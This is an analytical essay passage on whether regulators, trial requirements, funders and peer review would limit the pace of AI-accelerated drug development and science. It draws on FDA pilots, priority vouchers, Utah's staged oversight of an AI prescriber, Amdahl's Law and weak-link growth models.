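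Before Elsa existed, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, published a plan for AI at the FDA, *Improving Regulator Capacity through Artificial Intelligence* (Lewis, 2024). Lewis argues that hiring alone can't keep up with a biotech boom. Lewis asks Congress to require a report on how the FDA buys AI tools, and recommends that the FDA organise its data, hold workshops for reviewers and bring in outside AI experts. The merged database partly meets the data recommendation.

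Its most useful proposal is a benchmark in which reviewers would use AI on old applications and the FDA would compare the results with the decisions people had made without it. As described, the test would use only drugs that the FDA had approved, so an AI that recommended approving everything would get a perfect score. The test would also need refused applications, and applications whose outcomes were never public, since a model's training data may include public outcomes. Someone would have to time the reviewers for the test to measure capacity as well as accuracy.

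### Showing regulators the data sooner

In April 2026 the FDA announced two "real-time" trials. AstraZeneca's is a Phase 2 trial in people with untreated mantle cell lymphoma, a blood cancer, and Amgen's is an early trial in small cell lung cancer.

Normally, hospitals send results to the company, which analyses them and later submits them to the FDA. For these trials, the FDA and each company agreed in advance on what to report immediately. Software from Paradigm Health then passes that information to the agency, according to Clinical Trials Arena. If a patient develops a fever or a tumour shrinks, reviewers can see it at once, Makary told RAPS.

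The FDA said that, at the launch, it had received and validated signals from AstraZeneca's trial, while Amgen was still choosing its final hospitals. This shows that the data can reach the agency, but not that either drug will reach patients sooner. No results on speed seem to have come out since.

Walsh told Axios there was an opportunity to cut 20, 30 or even 40 percent of overall trial time. That looks optimistic if the savings come only from removing waits. On IQVIA's figures, eliminating every gap between trials would save about 19 percent of the time from Phase 1 to the marketing application. To reach 40 percent, the trials themselves would have to be about 21 months shorter, and showing regulators each result immediately doesn't make patients enrol faster or tumours respond sooner.

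Looking at results early can also weaken the evidence if people act on what they see. Suppose a company tests its results five times during a trial, each time at the usual 5 percent significance level, and stops as soon as one result is significant. The chance of a false positive rises from 5 percent to about 14 percent. Statisticians can prevent this by setting a stricter threshold for each test, as long as they do so before the trial starts.

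Live data may also give reviewers more to do. Desai thinks AI agents working in hospital records could report 95 percent of side effects, compared with the 3 to 5 percent that people report now. That would be roughly 20 to 30 times as many reports, many of them false alarms. The FDA might receive evidence of a danger months sooner but need more staff or much better software to recognise it.

The FDA also proposed a wider pilot of AI in early-phase trials. Companies and academics asked it to clarify the pilot's aims and set specific metrics, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*. An obvious metric would be the number of days from the last patient's final visit to the decision to start the next trial, compared with similar trials that report results in the usual way.

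Other reforms aim at the start of testing. In September 2026 the FDA launched a pilot that pairs drug companies with research institutions to start human testing sooner (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). The health department is also funding new trial designs and considering an end to the traditional phases (Jensen, 2026, *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials*). Merging phases could remove the gaps between them, but companies would still have to do some of the work they now do in those gaps.

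### Priority vouchers

Makary's fastest route to approval was the national priority voucher, which he introduced in June 2025. For drugs that served one of five national priorities, such as affordability or domestic manufacturing, it promised a decision in one to two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. Voucher holders got more contact with FDA staff and rolling review, in which the agency reads finished parts of an application before the rest arrives. The legal standard for approval stayed the same, according to FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*.

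The FDA met its target for the first seven approvals. According to its announcements, they came 42 to 61 days after filing, with an average of 52, but rolling review moves some of the work to before the filing date. CSPI (2026), a consumer group that opposes the programme, counted from the announcement of each voucher instead and got an average of 102 days. Neither count isolates the effect of the voucher. The FDA approved one cancer drug three days after its voucher became public, when its review must have been nearly finished.

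Some of the seven were also unusually easy cases. One was an antibiotic that the FDA had first approved in 2002, and another was a higher dose of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The most informative case is orforglipron, a weight-loss pill with a new active ingredient. It was in none of the FDA's other expedited programmes, and the agency approved it 50 days after filing. So the FDA can review at least some new molecules in under two months of official time when it prioritises them.

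If a division gave every application its full attention in turn, the average wait would be shorter but throughput would stay the same. Suppose a division has five applications, each of which needs two months of its full attention. If it works on all five at once, it finishes them together after ten months. If it takes them one at a time, it finishes one every two months, and the average wait is six months.

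Real reviewers can't work quite like this, because they often have to wait for a company's answers or a factory inspection, and they need other applications to work on in the meantime. Applications also arrive at different times, so giving one priority can delay another that is nearly done. CSPI cites reports that the FDA's dermatology division had to work exclusively on one voucher drug and still asked for more time.

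The FDA's national priority voucher programme now seems to have stopped. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the agency had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them eight months or more ahead of the usual schedule. It had awarded no vouchers since Commissioner Makary left in May. Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the programme, but the health department says it is continuing. A new commissioner could settle the question, but the White House withdrew its nominee in November, according to *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton* (Gardner, 2026).

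Much of the criticism concerned who got the vouchers. CSPI found that ten of the 22 went to drugs from companies that had made pricing deals with the White House, and it could find no stated reason for 13 of them. Political appointees also sat on the council that discussed each drug. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor, called the programme "the worst of both worlds" in *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative* (Kuntz, 2026), because it risked political influence while many of the drugs might have qualified for other fast routes. A programme with published criteria and no political appointees could avoid these problems and keep the faster review.

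CSPI also argues that speed itself is dangerous. It cites a study in which drugs approved through expedited routes between 1997 and 2014 had a 38 percent higher rate of later safety changes to their labels than other drugs. This is a reason for caution, but expedited drugs often treat serious diseases in new ways, and some of these routes allow less evidence as well as faster review. So the comparison can't show whether reviewers miss more when they read the same evidence in two months instead of ten.

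### Asking for different evidence

Regulators can save far more time by changing the evidence they require than by reading it faster. One way is to accept a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. In the kidney example, inflammation is the surrogate, and accepting it saves 33 months of follow-up. But a drug can reduce inflammation without saving any kidneys, and the shorter trial couldn't detect that.

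Another way is to replace the trial's untreated group with an external control group of similar patients from hospital records or earlier trials. The kidney trial of 512 patients would then need at most 256, and at 30 a month it could enrol them in under nine months instead of 17. But the two groups may differ in ways the records don't show. If only the trial patients see a specialist every month, their kidneys might do better even if the drug doesn't work.

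External controls are most useful for rare diseases, where there may be too few patients to form both a treated group and a control group. Khair ElZarrad, a former FDA official, said on a conference panel reported by Borfitz that researchers now use AI more often to simulate control groups. The model predicts what would have happened to the trial's patients without the drug. It can correct for differences in age or severity, but only if its data include them.

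Approval decisions still seldom rest on such methods. Eglovitch (2026), in *DIA*, reports that applications for new drugs and biological products that used evidence from ordinary medical records or similar sources rose from four in fiscal year 2023 to ten in 2025. The FDA has also received more than 1,000 submissions that involve AI, but some use it for tasks such as choosing which patients to enrol, which need not replace any evidence from people.

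Smaller trials are the least controversial change when a drug works very well. In the earlier example, a trial of a drug with twice the effect needed 128 patients instead of 512 to show its benefit. The smaller trial is just as good at detecting that benefit, but worse at detecting harm. If the drug causes liver failure in one patient in 100, there is a 53 percent chance that none of the 64 people who take it in the smaller trial will have liver failure. With the 256 people who take it in the larger trial, the chance is 8 percent.

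AI may not fill that gap. At the meeting Eglovitch covered, FDA adviser Hussein Ezzeldin said that AI models are good at finding patterns but not rare events. A company could run a small trial for benefit and then follow several thousand patients after approval to look for harm, but those patients would be taking a risk that a larger trial might have revealed.

### Does faster discovery justify weaker proof?

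In their August 2026 Petrie-Flom Center essay, Epstein and Niazi argue that faster AI discovery does not justify shortening or skipping trials, though they expect companies to claim that it does. Finding a molecule in weeks is not evidence that it works in people. Their example is an Alzheimer's drug aimed at a mechanism that nobody has shown to affect the disease in humans. Only a trial can show whether patients benefit, however strongly a model predicts that they will.

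But they want the FDA to state which uncertainty each existing requirement resolves, and to drop a trial if laboratory data, records or a validated model can resolve that uncertainty instead. Companies would have to test such models against real patients' outcomes, not just against other models, and show reviewers their data and assumptions.

Some arithmetic supports their main argument. Under the usual standard, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to work in a trial, and a drug that works might have an 80 percent chance. The share of approved drugs that are useless therefore depends on the share of candidates that were useless.

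| Candidates that really work | Useless drugs among those that pass one trial | Useless drugs among those that pass two trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10 of 100 | 22% | 0.9% |

If AI produces many more drug candidates but a smaller share of them work, the FDA needs stronger proof than before to keep useless drugs off the market. If a larger share work, the FDA could accept weaker proof with the same result. The proof required depends on AI's success rate, not its speed, and nobody will know that rate until many more AI-designed drugs have finished Phase 3.

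The table also shows that requiring a second trial would deny patients eight useful drugs, because 40 of the 50 drugs that work pass one trial but only 32 pass two.

If the kidney drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, delaying approval for 33 months of extra follow-up would lead to 2,750 preventable deaths. Critics of the FDA think it has an incentive to be too careful, because approving a harmful drug leads to identifiable victims and public anger, while people who die waiting for a good drug usually never learn that it could have saved them.

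Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, tried to calculate the best approval standard by weighing the harm from approving bad drugs against the harm from rejecting good ones. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had few treatments, they found that the FDA should accept about a 24 to 28 percent chance that a useless drug passes, instead of 2.5 percent. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, they found even 2.5 percent too high. At the 24 percent standard, the 512-patient trial would need only about 160 patients.

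The FDA already accepts weaker evidence for some drugs through accelerated approval. It can approve a drug for a serious condition on a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and the company then has to confirm the benefit in a further trial. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) tracked 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved this way between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 43 percent had been shown to help patients live longer or better. The FDA had converted 63 percent to regular approval, so some received it without that proof.

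Both sides can cite this result, because fewer than half of the approved drugs had been shown to help patients, but patients got the effective ones years earlier. If 43 in 100 such drugs help and the other 57 do harm, early access still does more good than harm as long as the average harm from a bad drug is less than about three-quarters of the average benefit from a good one. Some of the unproven drugs may also work, since a trial can miss a real benefit or still be under way.

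This calculation assumes that someone finds out which drugs are bad and withdraws them promptly. Once a drug is on sale, its maker has less reason to test it quickly, and patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might not get it. The argument for early approval is therefore much stronger if the confirmatory trial is already enrolling patients when the FDA approves the drug.

### Oversight that loosens with experience

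A regulator can also start with strict supervision and relax it as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with Nolla Health's AI system, which has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit since October 2026. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, an article in Becker's Hospital Review, the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions before it takes effect, reviews those up to the 500th afterwards, and then checks a weekly sample.

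This saves more of the physician's time at each stage, but it could miss uncommon errors. If the AI makes a mistake in a share e of its prescriptions, and the physician checks n of them, the chance of finding no mistakes is

(1 − e)ⁿ

The table assumes a weekly sample of 50 and a physician who recognises every mistake.

| AI's true error rate | Chance of no errors in the first 100 | Chance of no errors in the first 500 | Chance of no errors in one weekly sample |
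|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 13% | less than 0.01% | 36% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% | 95% |

The first 500 checks would almost certainly reveal an error rate of 1 in 100, but would probably miss one of 1 in 1,000. At the lower rate, if the AI then wrote 1,000 prescriptions a week, about one patient a week would get a wrong one. The physician would need about 60 weekly samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of these mistakes. That delay may be acceptable for acne creams, which seldom do serious harm, but not for a drug that can stop the heart.

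An update to the AI could also introduce new errors after the strict checks have ended. The state could return to checking every prescription for a while after each update, or require the company to pass tests set in advance, as the FDA does with change control plans for devices.

Random samples are especially likely to miss mistakes concentrated in a small group. For example, doctors avoid some acne treatments during pregnancy. If one patient in 100 were pregnant, the first 100 prescriptions would include only about one for a pregnant patient, and a weekly sample of 50 would often include none. The physician could catch more of the dangerous mistakes with about the same effort by checking every prescription for a pregnant patient and fewer of the others.

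## Would these bodies, rather than discovery, set the pace of progress?

Reviewers, funders and regulators probably would not set the pace of progress in most fields. If AI makes discovery fast and cheap, trials are more likely to limit progress in medicine, and experiments and money are more likely to limit it in basic science. Mathematicians and programmers can often use a result before anyone has reviewed it.

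### Speeding up one stage

Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's Law to work out how much a faster part speeds up a whole machine. It also works for research whose stages follow one another. If discovery takes up a share d of the total time and becomes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − d) + d / s)

Suppose a new drug takes 12 years: four for discovery, seven for trials and one for regulatory review. Discovery then takes a third of the total time. These figures are rounded but fairly close to the measured timelines.

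| What changes | Years from start to sale | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery becomes 10 times as fast | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| Discovery becomes instant | 8 | 1.5 |
| Only review becomes instant | 11 | 1.1 |
| Discovery and review both become instant | 7 | 1.7 |
| Discovery becomes instant and trials take half as long | 4.5 | 2.7 |

Making discovery ten times as fast would save 3.6 years, and making it instant would save less than five months more. Instant review would save a year, which would matter a great deal to patients waiting for the drug, but trials would still take seven years.

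Regulatory review would matter more if trials became much shorter. Asimov Press quotes an interview in which Amodei guessed that trials might take one year with better drugs. If discovery were also instant, a one-year review would take up half of the total time.

### Many projects at once

Amdahl's formula applies to a single project, but drug companies run thousands at once. Suppose they put 100 new candidates into trials every year, trials and review take eight years, and ten of each year's candidates win approval. Patients then get ten new drugs a year. If trials and review took 16 years, patients would wait longer for the first drugs but would still get ten a year after that, as long as companies could find the money and participants to run twice as many trials at a time.

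If AI doubled the number of drug candidates and they succeeded as often as before, approvals would double too, but only eight years later. Until then, anyone who judged AI by counting new drugs would see no effect.

A long process does limit progress when each project has to wait for the results of the last. Five generations of a drug, each designed using the previous one's results in patients, would take 60 years at 12 years each. If discovery were instant, they would still take 40 years, and running more projects in parallel wouldn't produce the fifth generation any sooner.

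The pace of progress depends a lot on how many discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei says that many of biology's major discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another. He expects AI to make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. But he is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because experiments take time and scientists have to repeat and adjust them.

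Many of his examples are tools, such as gene editing and better microscopes, but medicines may depend more on earlier results in people. Ruxandra Teslo, writing for Asimov Press, points out that AI systems for drug development learn mostly from data on cells and animals, which are imperfect guides to human biology. Better data would have to come from human trials, so slow trials would also delay improvements to the AI.

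### Better candidates

AI could also increase the number of new drugs by finding candidates that fail less often. If companies can test 100 candidates a year, a 10 percent success rate, about today's level, gives ten drugs. A 20 percent rate would give twenty without more or faster trials.

Instant review would add far fewer drugs. In the year it began, patients would get two years' worth, 20 instead of ten. After that they would get ten a year again, each a year earlier than they would have otherwise.

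Even a high success rate doesn't guarantee that companies will run the trials. Teslo's example is osteoporosis. A rat model predicts unusually well which osteoporosis drugs will work in people, and 83.7 percent of Phase 3 trials for the disease succeed, compared with about 58 percent across all diseases. Yet only two drug candidates remain in late-stage development.

The main reason is that, until recently, companies had to show that their drugs prevented fractures, which are infrequent even in high-risk patients. A Phase 3 trial that counts fractures typically enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. At a success rate of 83.7 percent, each success costs roughly $600 million to $1.2 billion, two to four times what all phases of trials cost for an average approved drug.

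Trials of osteoporosis drugs can be much shorter if they measure bone density instead of fractures. The FDA accepted hip bone density as a substitute in December 2025, after a 12-year effort. Teslo blames the delay on scattered data, weak funding and a slow, opaque regulatory process. The FDA's evidence requirements may therefore have held back new drugs for years, whether or not its reviewers had a backlog.

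Shorter trials seem to attract money. Teslo cites a 2015 study that found blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private investment than solid tumours. The FDA accepted early measurements in about 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers, but in about half of those for solid tumours. The two groups differ in other ways, but the study estimated that bringing a drug to market a year sooner would raise investment by 7 to 23 percent. By that estimate, instant review could lead to somewhat more new drugs as well as get them to market sooner.

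### Where people need permission

A slow reviewing body does the most harm where people can't use a result until it decides.

| Field | Can people use a result before review? | Likely limit if discovery becomes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | Yes | People's time to understand results and choose between them |
| Software and AI research | Usually | Computing power, data and work that AI can't yet do |
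| Laboratory biology | Yes, but some experiments need approval first | Experiments and grants |
| Medical software | Often not, because many products need clearance before sale | Sometimes the regulator |
| New drugs | Generally only in trials | Trials |

A mathematician can build on a computer-checked proof the day it appears. An AI company can try a new training method on its own machines and use it in its next model without peer reviewers' approval. Conferences still influence careers and help outsiders decide what to read, so their overload does some harm, but it needn't slow the company's research.

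Factors other than these bodies could set the pace of progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists shortages of human labour, computing power and data as possible bottlenecks in AI research. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), if AI takes over research tasks too slowly, the tasks left to people take up a growing share of the cost and eventually determine the pace.

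In laboratory biology, a funder's turnaround time may matter as well as its budget. Blekhman says in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that getting a grant takes 12 to 18 months. If a two-year project had to wait 15 months for money, the wait would take up 38 percent of the total 39 months. Well-funded laboratories can avoid much of this delay by holding several grants at once, but a new laboratory may have no other funding.

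Faster discovery would most obviously leave the regulator as the slow step in medical software, such as the kidney-measuring software described earlier.

### Getting round review

Scientists can already avoid waiting for a journal by posting a preprint, but then each reader has to decide how far to trust it. Suppose three referees would spend six hours each on a paper, or 18 hours in total. If 100 teams each spend two hours checking the preprint before building on it, they spend 200 hours. Doctors and journalists may not be able to check it at all. But peer review doesn't guarantee that a paper is sound. A leading journal reviewed and published the hydroxychloroquine paper that nobody could verify.

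Posting everything immediately also leaves readers with more to sort through. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite an analysis of over a billion citations in 241 subjects. It found that new ideas had more trouble breaking through in fields with more papers. The analysis can't prove that the number of papers caused this, but it suggests that readers' attention could limit progress even if every paper were posted immediately.

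Companies can publish results themselves, as Axiom Math and Anthropic did with their proofs. This works well when outsiders can run the proof checker. To check a laboratory finding, outsiders would need the data and methods, which the company may want to keep secret. If it keeps them secret, competitors may spend years repeating its failed experiments.

Drug companies can't sell a drug without approval, but they can choose where to test it. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the company notifies the regulator, which can still inspect or stop them. Teslo says sites there can start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast as in the United States, though she bases this on informal interviews with industry leaders.

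The time saved is small for one drug but could add up over repeated trials. Suppose an early trial takes six months to set up and six months to run. A team that learns from each trial before designing the next can complete six trials in six years. If set-up takes three months instead, the team can complete eight.

Without the FDA's separate check, the ethics committee has to judge whether the laboratory and animal data show the drug is safe enough to try. This requires expertise that an ordinary hospital's committee may not have. A company that wants to sell the drug in the United States must still satisfy the FDA later, so testing abroad doesn't avoid the large trials.

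### How quickly could the limits give way?

Amodei accepts that intelligence alone can't speed up everything. Cells grow at their own pace, some data don't exist yet, and laws protect people in trials. But he expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by developing better laboratory models of disease or helping create places where trials involve less bureaucracy.

He also thinks many discoveries wait for someone to have the right idea. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. More intelligence might well have shortened that delay. The example applies less to medicines, because someone who has the idea for a treatment still has to show that it works in patients.

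Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. If the process took about a year from start to finish, he argues, "a few tries" would allow radical change within a decade. His forecast for medicine depends heavily on that one-year figure. If trials and review still took eight years, a decade would allow one full try and the start of another.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to take decades. They say better AI methods have to become useful products, and people and organisations then have to change how they work. AlphaZero, an AI system, could learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand road tests only as fast as safety allowed. They think that drug testing and similar experiments face "hard limits", and that society should not allow a rapid increase in experiments on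 people just to speed up AI.

They also give an example of what careful testing can reveal. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, sometimes for the sepsis it was supposed to predict.

"AI as Normal Technology" attributes slow change partly to regulation, citing the FDA's supervision of medical devices. But the average 510(k) review, which covers devices similar to ones already on the market, takes about five months, so review itself can't account for decades of delay. In the paper's historical comparison, electricity took nearly 40 years to raise productivity noticeably because factories first had to be redesigned around it, which didn't require a regulator's approval.

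### Weak links

Economists have a more general version of Amdahl's Law. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones argue that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". When machines make some tasks cheap, the tasks that remain slow account for a larger share of the total cost. Later papers call these tasks weak links. The idea applies to research as well as to ordinary goods.

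Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, one of the three economists, applies it to a laboratory with a fixed budget. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that now take a share x of research spending. With bottlenecks of the strength that Jones considers typical, the most that progress can speed up is

maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − x)²

People's work accounts for about two thirds of research spending, and equipment, buildings and materials for the rest.

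| Tasks at which AI becomes infinitely productive | Share of spending (x) | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the non-human tasks | 17% | 1.4 |
| All of the non-human tasks | 33% | 2.25 |
| Those, and a quarter of people's tasks | 50% | 4 |
| Those, and nine tenths of people's tasks | 93% | 225 |

Amdahl's Law gave a speed-up of only 1.5 when a third of the work was done instantly. Jones gets 2.25 because the laboratory can spend the money it saves on the remaining tasks and do 1.5 times as much of them. A drug company could spend its savings from discovery on more trials, or on more hospitals to enrol patients sooner. But money can't shorten a three-year follow-up, so 1.5 is a better guide to how soon a particular drug arrives.

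On the same assumptions, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over more than half of the tasks people now do. Jones expects large gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and perhaps modest ones in drug development. Previous research on hundreds of fields supports the estimate of how strong bottlenecks typically are, but it measured the effects of differences in a team's people, not its machines.

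In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) extend the argument to the whole economy. They estimate that infinite productivity in a third of the US economy would raise output by only 18 percent. If 95 percent of tasks became infinitely productive, output would be about 3.6 times as high. In their model, growth becomes explosive only when machines take over the last tasks that limit output, which could happen by about 2060 if the whole economy automated as fast as the computer industry has.

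Critics think that could happen sooner. Bayesian Investor expects earlier automation and therefore, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the economists' fastest scenario. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough. The two sides disagree mainly about how long the weak links will last.

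Human checking might be the last of these limits to go. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls it the ultimate weak link, and argues that even if AI does 99 percent of the work, the 1 percent that requires human oversight will hold back growth. On Jones and Tonetti's assumptions, output could still rise about sevenfold before the last 1 percent stopped it from rising further. The share that requires human oversight can also shrink. A proof assistant lets people check the statement of a theorem instead of 15,000 pages of argument, and Utah's doctors will eventually check only a sample of the AI's acne prescriptions. It is much less clear how to shrink the human part of a drug trial, since patients have to take the drug.

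### What the Covid-19 vaccines showed

Governments set the rules for approving drugs, so they could change them if AI produced enough promising drugs. The Covid-19 vaccines are the best evidence that governments can change them quickly.

A new vaccine takes five to ten years to develop on average, mostly because of trials, according to *Accelerating vaccine trials* (Humphreys and Eaton, 2021). *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* recounts that scientists shared the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus on January 12, 2020, and that at least ten vaccines had some form of authorisation by the end of the year. Pfizer and BioNTech began their large trial in late July, applied to the FDA on November 20 and received emergency authorisation on December 11.

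Developers saved much of this time by overlapping stages of the work. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report on the US vaccine programme, found that companies combined trial phases or ran them at the same time, and began large-scale manufacturing before the trials finished. Some trials also overlapped with animal studies. The FDA made its decision in three weeks instead of about a year, which accounts for between a tenth and a quarter of the time saved compared with an average vaccine. Regulators also had to accept the overlapping trials, so their flexibility saved more time than the faster decision alone.

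By 2020, researchers had been developing mRNA vaccines, the type that Pfizer and Moderna made, for over a decade, according to *Future-Proofing European Pharmaceutical Regulatory and Market Access Practices*. Studies of related viruses had already shown which protein to target. An AI-designed drug with an unfamiliar mechanism wouldn't have that head start.

The companies still ran large trials, enrolling tens of thousands of people and waiting for enough of them to fall ill to compare the groups. The FDA wanted at least two months of follow-up for half of the participants. The results came quickly, partly because the virus was spreading so fast. A trial that has 30,000 participants and needs 150 infections takes two and a half months if two in every 1,000 participants catch the virus each month, but 25 months if the disease is a tenth as common. Osteoporosis trials that count fractures are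 slow for the same reason.

This speed was expensive. The United States paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work. Historically, about a third of vaccine candidates that enter trials reach the public, according to *From Bench to the Clinic*. If a government backs six candidates, each with an independent one-in-three chance, it has a 91 percent chance of at least one success, but on average four will fail. The US programme backed vaccines that worked in different ways, so they were less likely to all fail for the same reason. Governments are unlikely to spend like this on every promising drug.

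The rush also delayed other work. The FDA took years to clear its backlog of medical devices, and some Dutch ethics committees thought other studies had waited longer. Emergency authorisation allowed temporary use while the large trials continued, so people took the vaccines before anyone knew how long protection would last. The speed made some people wary. Humphreys and Eaton describe an 81-year-old woman near Paris who didn't want her appointment because she thought Pfizer must have rushed the vaccine.

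Amodei thinks regulators were still too slow and arguably should have approved the mRNA vaccines in about two months instead of nine. Nine months is roughly the time from the first injection in a US trial in March 2020 to authorisation. Two months after that injection, the large trials hadn't begun, and researchers had safety data and antibody measurements from only a few dozen people. Because the vaccines worked, earlier approval might have saved many lives, though factories could have supplied few doses that early. But at two months regulators did not know the vaccines worked, and most vaccine candidates fail.

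The Covid-19 vaccines therefore support Amodei's view that a drug can get through trials and review in about a year, at least when the disease is common, the drug works very well and governments pay for failures. They are weaker evidence that regulators could move this fast for hundreds of AI-designed drugs at once.

### How to tell whether a reviewing body is the limit

If a reviewing body were holding back progress, its backlog should contain a growing number of good submissions, not just weak ones. A journal could track how long its accepted papers had waited, and send a random sample of desk rejections to referees to see how many good papers it was turning away. The FDA could count overdue applications, along with drugs it first refused and later approved without asking for another trial.

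Review capacity was a limit under Europe's medical device rules for a while, because notified bodies could not have replaced all the old certificates by the original deadline. But those certificates covered products already on sale, so the shortage mainly threatened existing devices. The European Research Council is limited by money instead, since it has already reviewed the good proposals that it can't fund.

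The other test is to increase a body's capacity and see whether useful results arrive sooner. A hospital could send a random half of its study plans to an ethics board that meets weekly and the rest to one that meets monthly, then count the days until each study enrols its first patient. Faster approval might make little difference to that date, because many British studies already open late after approval and some would spend longer waiting for the hospital instead.

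The FDA could test this by giving extra reviewers to randomly chosen divisions, then comparing divisions on how soon drugs reached patients and how many reached them each year. If drugs arrived a few months earlier but their number stayed the same, review was causing some delay, but something else was limiting the number of drugs. The priority vouchers can't settle this, because they moved the FDA's existing staff to favoured drugs and may have slowed others.

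Neither test would have detected the problem with osteoporosis drugs. Companies weren't starting the trials, so no applications piled up, and extra reviewers would have had none to review. Now that the FDA accepts hip bone density in place of fractures, the number of new candidates entering late-stage trials over the next few years should help show whether the evidence requirement was the obstacle.
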